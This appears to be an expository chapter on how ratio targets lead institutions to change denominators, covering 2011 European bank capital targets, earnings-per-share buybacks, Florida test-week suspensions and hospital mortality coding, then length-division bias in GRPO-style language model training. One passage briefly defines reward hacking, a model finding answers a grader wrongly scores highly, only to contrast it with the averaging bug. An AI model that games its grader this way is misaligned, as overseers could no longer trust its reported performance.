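The marginal-versus-average rule shows when changing a denominator would improve a ratio, but not how often organisations change it for that reason. A change that follows a new target may have other causes. Banks lend less in a recession, firms buy back shares when they run out of good projects, and hospitals admit older patients as the population ages. To attribute a change to the target, we need to estimate how the denominator would have changed without it, using similar organisations that had no target or had already met theirs and so had little reason to react.

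Researchers have found good comparisons of this kind for banks and listed companies. The evidence on schools is thinner. Most hospital studies only compare earlier years with later ones, but they measure how much of an improvement came from the denominator.

### European banks in 2011

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners will lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe loan of the same size:

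capital ratio = core tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets

Core tier 1 was the regulators' name for the capital best able to absorb losses. A bank with 7 of core tier 1 capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 7 percent. It can reach 9 percent by raising another 2 of capital or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about 78. Regulators usually prefer that banks raise capital, because if many banks cut their lending at once, businesses can't borrow.

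In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their capital ratios to 9 percent by the end of June 2012. The previous minimum was 5 percent, and few people expected such a large increase. In each country the authority picked banks from the largest down until they covered at least half of the national banking sector. The size cut-off therefore differed between countries, and many of the banks it picked were no bigger than banks it left out elsewhere. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, used this overlap to match banks that had the new target with similar banks that didn't.

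The banks with the target raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the banks without it. In *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, a summary of the study, Mosk reports that core capital grew by 19 percent in both groups, so the extra 1.9 points came from the denominator. The banks with the target mainly cut lending to companies and households.

Debt overhang seems to be part of the reason. When a bank has a lot of debt, its owners would be paying for new capital that mostly makes its existing lenders safer. Consistent with this explanation, banks with more subordinated debt, which is repaid only after other debts, were more likely to shrink their assets.

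To check whether lending fell because companies wanted fewer loans, Gropp and colleagues looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. If a company needs less money, all its banks should lend it less, but the banks with the target cut their syndicated lending by 17 percentage points relative to the others. Their customers couldn't fully replace the loans elsewhere. Companies that had depended heavily on these banks had asset growth 4 points lower than companies that depended on them less, investment growth 6 points lower and sales growth 5 points lower. Unlisted companies account for this result, probably because they have fewer other places to borrow.

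### Inflating the numerator as well

The capital ratio is meant to make banks safer, and getting rid of their riskiest loans may do that. So it matters whether these banks became safer.

*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the same 2011 exercise and found no sign that the banks had become safer. The price of insurance against their default moved no differently from that of the comparison group. For the banks that started with the least capital, a standard accounting measure of distance from insolvency worsened relative to similar banks.

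Their study also complicates the first finding, because the numerator, regulatory capital, grew much faster than the banks' equity. Regulatory capital starts from the equity in a bank's accounts, and regulators then deduct items that might be worth little in a crisis, such as goodwill (the premium a bank paid when it bought another company). From 2010 to 2012 the average bank with the target increased its regulatory capital by 16.2 percent but its book equity by only 6.1 percent. More than half of the new capital came from smaller deductions. Deutsche Bank, for example, reported that its core capital had risen from €36.3 billion to €38.0 billion, mainly because of lower deductions.

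Both groups of banks reported similar growth in capital, but the banks with the target got more of theirs from the deductions. Gropp and colleagues calculate that without this help, those banks would not have improved materially relative to the comparison group, even with their smaller risk-weighted assets. The banks seem to have used whatever was cheaper than raising money from shareholders, whether it changed the numerator or the denominator. Adding to the numerator also raises the ratio more than cutting the same amount from the denominator. A bank with 9 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets can reach 10 percent by reporting 1 more of capital or by shedding 10 of risk-weighted assets.

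National supervisors had to approve each bank's plan, and a supervisor worried about a local credit shortage might well prefer that a bank reduce its deductions from capital rather than stop lending. Banks inflated their capital ratios more in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where people expected credit to tighten.

Other evidence on banks is more favourable. Macrosynergy's *How banks have adjusted to higher capital requirements* quotes a study of 85 banks in which new capital added 3.9 percentage points to the capital ratio, 2.5 of them from retained profits. The study found no sharp cuts in lending. However, it doesn't show how much capital the banks would have raised anyway, and in 2011 the banks without a target raised plenty. Time may also explain some of the difference, since profits build up slowly and the 2011 exercise gave banks only eight months.

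Mosk proposes setting a target for the amount of new capital instead of the ratio, as American regulators did in their 2009 stress test. A bank can't meet that kind of target by cutting loans, but it could still do so by reducing its deductions, so regulators would also have to settle what counts as capital.

### Share buybacks before an earnings announcement

Listed companies report their profit as earnings per share, and analysts publish forecasts of the figure. A company about to miss those forecasts can raise the ratio by buying back some of its shares, which removes them from the denominator.

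Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, give the example of a company with a billion shares that analysts expect to earn $3.00 a share this quarter. Its managers learn that the figure will be $2.99. If they spend $600 million buying back shares at $60 each, 990 million shares remain. The company loses $5.25 million of after-tax interest on that money, so its profit falls from $2.99 billion to about $2.985 billion, but earnings per share rise to $3.01.

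The marginal-versus-average rule applies here too. The $60 that buys one share would have earned about 53 cents after tax that quarter, far below the average of $2.99 per share, so removing the share raises the average. If the shares are worth only $40, the buyback still raises earnings per share, even though it transfers money from the remaining shareholders to those who sell.

Companies also buy back shares for reasons unrelated to earnings forecasts. A firm with poor prospects, for example, may cut investment and return cash to shareholders at the same time, so a correlation between buybacks and low investment is weak evidence that buybacks reduce investment. Almeida and colleagues calculated what each company would have reported without a buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with companies that would have just met it. Missing or meeting a forecast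 by a cent is mostly luck, and the two groups had similar investment and employment beforehand. Only the first group, however, had a reason to change the denominator. This is a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump at a threshold where everything else should change smoothly.

Among companies that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback, about 3.5 percent made one large enough to add a cent to earnings per share, compared with fewer than 1.5 percent of those that would have just met it. When Almeida and colleagues restricted the comparison to companies very close to the threshold, the difference was between 5 and 10 percentage points. So the target more than doubled the rate of these buybacks, although most companies that were about to miss still didn't make one. One reason is the cost. In the example, adding two cents to earnings per share took 1 percent of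 the company's market value, more than four times what an average company spent on buybacks in a quarter.

Over the next four quarters, the companies that would have just missed spent less on other things:

| | Reduction, as a share of the sample average |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | about 10% |
| Employees | about 5% |
| Research and development | about 3% |

They also ran down their cash, but they didn't borrow more or issue new shares.

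Two further comparisons make it more likely that buybacks caused these cuts. About a third of companies mentioned earnings per share in their proxy statements, the documents that tell shareholders about matters such as executive pay. Both the jump in buybacks and the cuts were much stronger in those companies. Companies that were short of money, and so couldn't easily buy back shares, showed no significant cuts. If missing the forecast had harmed investment in some other way, we would expect these companies to have made cuts too.

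The size of the effect is less certain. Almeida and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of buybacks went with about 30 cents less capital spending per quarter. Over four quarters that is $1.20, more than the buyback cost, so a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation. Their results cover only companies whose earnings were close to forecast. A company that buys back shares because it thinks they are cheap may not cut anything.

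### Whether the buybacks did harm

Almeida and colleagues found no harm to shareholders on average. Companies that used a buyback to beat the forecast saw their share price rise by about as much as companies that beat it unaided, so investors rewarded the higher ratio largely regardless of how managers had achieved it. But shares of companies that also cut investment, jobs or research in the same quarter did 0.23 percent worse than those of companies that bought back shares without such cuts.

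The two groups also had similar later performance, measured by return on assets. But return on assets is itself a ratio, and a company that spends idle cash on its own shares should see it rise, because the company then has fewer assets and the cash was earning little. An unchanged return could therefore hide a small loss elsewhere.

Productivity is a better test because it compares what a factory produces with the labour, equipment and materials it uses. In *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold method to American census data on individual plants. They found that the incentive to buy back shares lowered productivity in plants and in whole companies. They attribute this to less investment in technology that raises productivity and to poor allocation of resources between plants.

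An earlier version of the paper, *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, 2021), estimates that productivity across the whole company fell by about 1.3 percent from one year before the near miss to three years after. In normal times these companies favoured their better plants, but after a near miss they cut good and bad plants alike. Cutting the weakest plants first would have raised average productivity. Productivity fell only at companies with more of their plants in states with stronger unions, and the 2021 paper suggests that labour rules made selective cuts harder. The 2026 paper adds financial constraints, agency problems and the cost of making changes as possible obstacles.

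A buyback is still a real improvement when a company has cash and nothing useful to do with it, just as selling assets that earned less than the cost of capital was in the case of residual income. Work by some of the same economists also found that short-term earnings pressure had a positive effect on innovation. They suggest this is because research depends less on the labour rules that made factory cuts so inefficient.

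### Suspensions during test weeks

Keeping one weak pupil away from a test raises a school's average score slightly. If 50 pupils would average 300 points and one of them would score 200, that pupil's absence raises the average to about 302.

The economist David Figlio tested whether Florida schools used suspensions in this way. Low-achieving pupils might get longer suspensions simply because they behave worse. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that Figlio therefore compared pupils suspended for the same incident, which removes much of the difference in how serious the offence was. The study used 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. The school suspended two pupils in each incident, and in 60 percent of incidents one got a longer suspension than the other.

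Low achievers got longer suspensions, 2.35 days on average compared with 1.91 for high achievers. Schools treated them more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the state tests, and only in the grades whose scores counted for the school. This timing is good evidence that the target affected who was in the denominator. Even if low achievers play a worse part in fights, it's hard to see why that would become more common just before a test, and only in those grades.

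The study is weaker evidence that school results changed much. Jay Greene, an education researcher who had also studied Florida's tests, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. That seems right for most schools, because suspensions are uncommon, an extra half day of suspension often won't include the test, and each missing pupil changes the average only slightly.

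A spokeswoman for Florida's education department said that keeping low scorers away from tests would no longer help schools, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. That depends on how the state measures improvement. If it compares this year's average with last year's, a school can still gain by suspending weak pupils this year, though it must suspend as many next year to keep the gain. If it averages each pupil's own progress, a school gains by excluding pupils who are likely to progress slowly. These may not be the lowest scorers, who often have the most room to improve. The change probably made excluding low scorers less useful but still left schools able to gain by changing which pupils are counted.

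Removing pupils from a graduation cohort can change a school's results much more, but the California audit couldn't distinguish removals made in response to the target from those caused by careless record-keeping.

### Two ways to lower a hospital's mortality ratio

A hospital that treats very sick people will have more deaths than one that treats sprained ankles. To compare them fairly, statisticians estimate each patient's risk of dying from details such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses, and add up the risks to get the number of deaths they would expect. The hospital standardised mortality ratio is then

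100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

A score above 100 means more deaths than expected. Here a lower ratio is better, so the hospital benefits from a larger denominator.

If 110 patients die in a hospital where the model expects 100 deaths, the hospital scores 110. If staff then record every patient's other illnesses more fully, the expected number might rise to 110 and the score fall to 100. This pads the denominator, although the new entries may be accurate.

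The hospital can also take patients out of the calculation. Many versions of the ratio exclude palliative patients, who are receiving end-of-life care and are not expected to be cured. Suppose staff reclassify as palliative ten patients who died, each of whom the model had given a 40 percent risk of death. Observed deaths fall by 10 but expected deaths fall by only 4, so the score becomes 100/96, or about 104. Removing someone who died almost always helps, because it subtracts a whole death from the numerator and only a fraction of one from the denominator. In both cases, the number of patients who die stays the same.

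### Palliative coding in Canada

Canada announced in 2007 that it would publish standardised mortality ratios for its large hospitals, and released the first results that November. In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox examined 12.6 million hospital stays from before and after the announcement. The national ratio fell by 8.55 points between 2004–2006 and 2008–2010. Over the same period, the number of patients with palliative care as their main diagnosis, adjusted for age, illness and treatment, rose by almost half.

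Chong and colleagues then put the palliative patients back into the calculation. They had to guess how likely these patients were to die, so they tried several methods. The ratio would have fallen by 6.35 points at most, and under one method it would have risen by 2.30. They conclude that palliative coding accounts for at least a quarter of the improvement.

Whether publication caused the change in coding is harder to say, because new national guidelines on palliative coding had come out in 2006. Hospitals whose results stayed unpublished offer a rough comparison:

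| Share of patients with any palliative diagnosis | 2004–2006 | 2008–2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with published ratios | 1.67% | 3.40% | 1.73 points |
| Hospitals without | 1.78% | 3.18% | 1.40 points |

The share rose in both groups. If the hospitals without published results show what would have happened without publication, then publication explains only 0.33 of the 1.73 points, or about a fifth. That estimate could be too low, since hospitals below the size limit may also have worried about their scores. Chong and colleagues also had to infer from a hospital's size whether its results were public. But most of the increase looks more like a response to the guidelines, or to real growth in palliative care, than gaming.

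*Palliative care coding practices in Canada since the introduction of guidelines* (2015), a later study of about 16 million hospital stays up to 2013, reports that the national ratio fell by 22 percent, or by 17 percent with palliative patients included, and calls the influence of coding modest. The difference of 5 points is just under a quarter of the fall. The two Canadian studies therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect and disagree mostly about whether it is large.

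### Recorded illnesses in England

In England, the more important change was how fully hospitals recorded patients' other illnesses. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, calculated a single mortality index for the whole period, so changes in the formula couldn't affect the trend. The index fell by 24 percent, from 112 to 85.

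Observed deaths, the numerator, fell 15 percent, from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions, while expected deaths, the denominator, rose 15 percent, from 3.9 to 4.5. Some of that rise was probably real, since patients were a year older on average and more of them came in as emergencies. But the share of patients with another recorded illness rose from 26 to 35 percent in five years, more than a change in the population could easily explain. When Jacques and colleagues left these illnesses out of the model, the index fell by 18 percent instead of 24. Better recording therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, as it did in Canada. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because these hospitals were changing a different part of the record.

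The other three quarters weren't all due to better hospitals. Death rates in the general population fell by 10 percent in the same period, and some patients who would once have died in hospital may have died at home. But audits of heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures also found that fewer patients were dying, which gives some independent support for a real improvement in care.

The study can't show that the published ratios made hospitals record more illnesses. England also introduced payment by results in these years, which may have given hospitals a financial reason to record more. Fuller records are also useful to doctors, whatever the motive for keeping them. If a hospital had been leaving out half its patients' illnesses, its ratio was unfairly high, and correcting the denominator made the measure more accurate.

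National averages can also hide large effects in particular hospitals. In Canada, 6 of the 84 hospitals with published results would have scored at least 10 points worse if palliative patients had been included. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* describes a graph in which English hospitals recording about 2.5 diagnoses per patient had ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those recording nearly 6. The data were widely scattered, and Dr Foster, the company that published the ratios, maintained that the depth of coding had no significant effect. Jacques and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which ignoring patients' other illnesses moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16 percent of hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. Coding therefore probably mattered little for most trusts, but a 5-point difference could change the rating of a trust near the threshold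 for a bad one.

### Denominators that move by accident

A sudden change in expected deaths may have nothing to do with a target. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) investigated an English trust with two hospitals after its ratio jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately instead of looking only at the ratio. Staff at one hospital had begun recording fewer illnesses per patient, which lowered the number of expected deaths and so raised the ratio. The change was probably not deliberate, since it made the hospital look worse.

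National rules can have a similar effect. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that changes in how English hospitals coded sepsis altered which patients counted as sepsis cases and how many deaths the model predicted among them. Chong and colleagues mention that England broadened its definition of palliative care in 2007 and narrowed it again in 2010, and that the share of deaths coded as palliative rose and fell with these changes. Coding thus depends strongly on the rules, but the fall also suggests that a clear definition can reverse an increase.

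### When hospitals changed the numerator

Hospitals sometimes respond to a bad ratio by reducing deaths. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has sent English trusts an alert when too many patients with a particular condition die. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) followed 172 alerts sent to 93 trusts.

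| Average per month, for the condition in the alert | Observed deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Last three months up to the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 |
| About a year later | 2.20 | 1.93 |

Expected deaths stayed almost the same, and nearly all of the improvement came from the numerator. If trusts had responded by recording more illnesses, expected deaths would have gone up.

That rules out padding, but it doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives. Trusts got alerts after unusually high numbers of deaths, which tend to fall again without any intervention. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have produced up to 19 percent of the alerts. Deaths also began to fall sooner than an investigation would normally take effect. A trust could in principle have moved one or two deaths a month to a different diagnosis, a change that would be hard to detect among 46 admissions. Still,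 this is one of the few cases where researchers could track both the numerator and the denominator after a warning, and the denominator barely changed.

### Closing one route

In 2011 England adopted a new official indicator of hospital mortality, partly to prevent gaming. Hawkes explains in *Government uses new method to judge performance of hospitals* that it counts deaths up to 30 days after treatment, so a hospital can't improve its score by sending dying patients home. It also includes every palliative patient, so relabelling a patient as palliative no longer removes them from the count.

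But the indicator still adjusts for patients' other illnesses, because otherwise hospitals with sicker patients would look worse than they are. Jacques and colleagues calculated the same index for earlier years, when fuller recording accounted for about a quarter of the fall. The new rules therefore set who is in the group, but hospitals still control the information that determines how much each patient adds to the denominator. Jacques and colleagues suggest comparing each hospital with its own previous year, which would at least reveal a sudden change in coding.

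### Which cases come to light

We can't tell from these studies what share of ratio targets lead people to change the denominator, because researchers don't choose which targets to study at random. They need a sharp deadline or threshold to make a convincing comparison, and those also put people under the most pressure. A bank with eight months to reach 9 percent, or a company one cent below its forecast, has more reason to manipulate a ratio than a manager with a vague annual goal.

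Scandals are an even worse guide. Two English trusts attracted attention because they labelled about half of their deaths as palliative, but a trust that raised its share from 10 to 13 percent would probably have gone unnoticed. Studies that cover a whole country's hospitals or listed companies are less selective, and they find smaller effects than the famous cases suggest.

Studies can also be biased toward undercounting. A suspension or a diagnosis leaves a record, but refusing to admit a student or patient leaves little trace, so studies may miss what could be the most common way of changing a denominator. Estimating how often institutions respond in these ways would require listing many ratio targets before knowing which had gone wrong, then following all of them.

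## Response length in the training of language models

In language model training, a denominator can change without anyone trying to change it, unlike when a bank cuts its lending to reach a capital ratio. This happens because the training procedure divides by a number that depends on what the model writes. The best-studied example is the number of tokens in an answer.

### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common method for training models to reason through a problem before answering. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published it in 2024 and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It works as follows:

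1. For each question, the current model writes a group of G answers.
2. Each answer gets a reward R. In mathematics this is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/std.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

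All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, normally trains a second model to estimate advantages, which is expensive. For each question, GRPO tries to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ)Aᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for some small ε, so that a single update can't change the model too much. Before the first update ρ is 1, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, apart from the 1/G that all answers share.

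If a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, dividing by the answer's length | Weight per token, dividing by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
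| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum over tokens. The standard formula for raising expected reward multiplies the gradient of that whole sum by the advantage A, without dividing by the answer's length L. Dividing by L has the same effect as replacing A with A/L. The long wrong answer has ten times as many tokens as the short one, so the algorithm treats it as only a tenth as bad, even though the token weights add up to −1 for both answers.

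If the model is equally likely to give any of the four answers, an update mostly moves probability from the short wrong answer to the short right one and has little effect on the probabilities of the long ones. After many updates, the right answers tend to be short and the remaining wrong answers tend to be long. This is the same padding as in the earlier example, where a fixed penalty was spread over more steps.

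### A divisor in the loss

This failure doesn't require the model to plan anything. The reward for a wrong answer is 0 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so a model that understood its reward and tried to maximise it would have no reason to make wrong answers longer. The loss divides by length only after the model has written its answers, which changes how strongly the algorithm responds to them. Long wrong answers persist because the algorithm suppresses them less than short ones.

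The fault lies in how the code averages the loss. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. Here the grades are correct, so a better grader wouldn't help, and engineers have to check the averaging rather than look for answers with undeserved rewards.

### The analysis by Liu and colleagues

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of the growth might come from the division by length.

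Liu and colleagues also looked at five open-source code libraries for training language models with PPO: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but the code in all five did. Some of this code was older than GRPO, so the error didn't start with GRPO. They conjecture, plausibly, that it came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Engineers pack that text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over tokens divides every block by the same number and does no harm. In reinforcement learning, the same operation divides by the length of the answer, which the model controls.

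The fix is to replace the answer's length in the denominator with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens an answer may have. Any constant works, because changing it only scales the whole update. Liu and colleagues also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, and named the resulting method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by using each to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Answers got longer under both methods while rewards rose, but only GRPO's kept getting longer after rewards had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO. The two methods also produced answers of different lengths with a version of Llama-3.2-3B, so the result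 isn't limited to one family of models.

These experiments removed the length and standard-deviation divisors at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the length divisor. It is still the more likely cause of the longer wrong answers, because the standard deviation is the same for every answer to a question and can't favour long wrong answers over short ones. Some of the growth in length may also reflect better reasoning, since answers grew longer under Dr. GRPO too while the model was improving.

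### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In a group of eight answers, four of them right, the rewards differ from their average by 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 doubles this to 1. If only one answer is right, the differences are 0.875 for the right answer and −0.125 for the others, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 roughly triples them, giving advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. The division therefore increases the second question's weight by about 50% relative to the first. The increase is the same for a question with seven right answers out of eight.

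If we ignore length and assume very large groups, we can work out what this version of GRPO maximises. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by it gives the gradient of

2 arcsin √p

so the algorithm increases the average of this quantity over questions instead of the average of p. Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as raising one from 50 to 51 percent, and so does going from 98 to 99.

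This is much less troubling than the length divisor. The new quantity always rises with p, so making the model worse at a question never increases it. The change only affects which questions get priority when improving on one means doing worse on another. Someone might want hard questions to count for more, but it's less obvious why nearly solved ones should.

When all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each question in two popular training sets. Only 46.9 percent of the questions in one set and 27.1 percent in the other had both right and wrong answers.

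A simple way to avoid giving extra weight to questions whose rewards are nearly all equal is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated), a survey, describes a method called Lite PPO that does this. Lite PPO still subtracts each question's own average reward, but it avoids the very small divisors that these questions would produce if each were divided by its own standard deviation.

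### Measuring the gap between right and wrong answers

If the analysis of the length divisor is correct, wrong answers should become longer than right ones during training. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, observed this in Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. When they used a simpler method to train the same model only on its right answers, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

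So the growth seems to come from training on wrong answers, as the analysis predicts. But the experiment removed the wrong answers and kept the divisor, and penalising wrong answers could lengthen them for reasons unrelated to the divisor. For example, a model might learn to keep trying when an approach fails.

Dropping wrong answers removes the bias but can also lower accuracy. A model trained only on right answers solved 54 percent of the Countdown problems, compared with 71 percent under GRPO, although a smaller model did slightly better without wrong answers. Mu and colleagues found that models trained only on wrong answers did about as well as models trained on both, and coped better with misleading text in the question.

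Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about the divisor. They measured the difference between the average lengths of right and wrong answers, as a share of the overall average length. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers became much longer than right ones under GRPO and another method that also divides by each answer's own length.

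A gap of this kind doesn't prove bias by itself, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. But two otherwise different methods share both the divisor and the gap, which makes the divisor a more likely explanation. Nohara and colleagues also found that both methods were unstable on this model but not on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long answers by imitating a stronger model. The first model's answers to the same question varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times the average, compared with 0.45 times for the second. The division can only distort training when lengths differ, so it should matter most early on, before a model has settled into a consistent way of answering.

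### Dividing by all the tokens in the group

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, sums the loss over every token in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Within a group, each token's weight is then proportional to its answer's advantage, regardless of the answer's length.

Many engineers adopted DAPO's divisor because they wanted long correct answers to count for more, not because they worried about long wrong ones. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. Dividing by each answer's length would weaken the updates to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which trains a model to prove mathematical theorems, reports that training collapsed when the loss was averaged within each answer and was more stable with DAPO's divisor.

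DAPO's divisor doesn't remove the bias completely, because the group's total token count includes the answer's own length. The table shows how the penalty per token changes if a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens instead of 100, when every other answer in the group has 100.

| Divisor | Penalty per token at 1,000 tokens, as a share of the penalty at 100 |
|---|---|
| The answer's own length | 10% |
| All tokens in a group of 4 | 31% |
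| All tokens in a group of 16 | 64% |
| A constant | 100% |

The long answer also weakens the updates for all the other answers in its group, so questions that need long answers count for less per token. Both effects are smaller if the total covers a large batch of questions. Dividing by a constant avoids them, which is why *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses one to train a vision model on dense images.

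*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects to DAPO's divisor for a different reason. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so right and wrong answers have equal total weight if they are equally long. If the wrong answers are ten times as long, they have ten times the total weight, and suppressing them dominates the update. The paper calls this a coupling of sign and length. Dividing by each answer's own length removes the coupling by giving every answer the same total weight regardless of length, but the paper considers that unsatisfactory too.

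A constant divisor has the same coupling within a group, and so does the exact gradient of expected reward, so the coupling isn't a bias in Liu and colleagues' sense, though it may still make training less stable. Removing both divisors gives the right direction on average, but the result can still vary too much between batches to be useful.

Practical advice still conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, recommends averaging within each answer to stop answers from gradually getting longer. It claims that dividing by the total number of tokens across all answers weakens the per-token penalty for a long wrong answer. This is backwards, because dividing by the answer's own length weakens that penalty.

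### Why sequence-level methods can shorten answers

GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of one token at a time. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, compares the probabilities of whole answers. A product over thousands of tokens can become extremely large or small, so GSPO takes its Lth root:

sᵢ = (ρᵢ₁ × ρᵢ₂ × … × ρᵢL)^(1/L)

The gradient of the loss still contains a factor of 1/L, although the formula for the loss no longer divides by L. The factor comes from differentiating the logarithm of sᵢ, which is 1/L times the sum of the logarithms of the token ratios.

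*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the bias is stronger in GSPO than in GRPO. When GSPO clips an answer, it drops all of the answer's tokens from the update, and with the usual settings it drops more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among right answers the divisor favours short ones. In the paper's experiments with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under otherwise identical conditions, answers grew longer with GRPO but collapsed to a short length with GSPO.

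The proposed fix multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the factor 1/L. The average answer to test questions grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model's score rose from 11.8 to 14.7 percent and the larger model's from 76.7 to 83.6 percent. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 59.2 to 76.3 percent.

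Removing the length factor made answers longer here but shorter in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Both results fit the analysis, because the direction of the bias depends on whether right or wrong answers have more influence on the update. We therefore can't use growth in answer length to judge whether a method is biased.

Response length also depends on the training questions. With GSPO and the same vision-language model, adding a set of harder mathematics questions made response length grow instead of collapse. The corrected method still scored higher on average in that setting, 45.9 compared with 43.6, so its benefit isn't limited to preventing a collapse.

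Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out in *ReSPO* that the Lth root also distorts the comparison between the new model and the old. If every token in an answer has become 1 percent less likely, then s is 0.99 whatever the length. But a 100-token answer has become about a third as likely, and a 1,000-token answer more than 20,000 times less likely. *ReSPO* uses the probability of the whole answer without taking a root, and controls extreme values with a smooth weighting function.

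### How much the bias matters

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also claims that the bias has little effect on GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It doesn't test this claim separately, but the advantages support the premise. With one right answer in eight, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each, or about −2.65 in total.

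This balance can keep the average length steady while right answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer. Nohara and colleagues found the bias in the gap between these two lengths. A model that writes long answers only when they are wrong wastes computing time, even if its average length is reasonable.

The effect on accuracy seems small in some settings. Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on right answers or only on wrong ones, which should make the bias as strong as possible, then repeated the training with Liu and colleagues' correction.

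| Trained on | AIME 2024, with the bias | AIME 2024, corrected | AMC 2023, with the bias | AMC 2023, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 34.95% | 33.18% | 68.77% | 68.34% |
| Right answers only | 34.01% | 33.65% | 69.48% | 68.73% |

The correction lowered all four scores, but by less than two points. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose answers varied little in length in the study by Nohara and colleagues, so we should expect the divisor to affect it less than it would a model that hasn't yet learned to write long answers.

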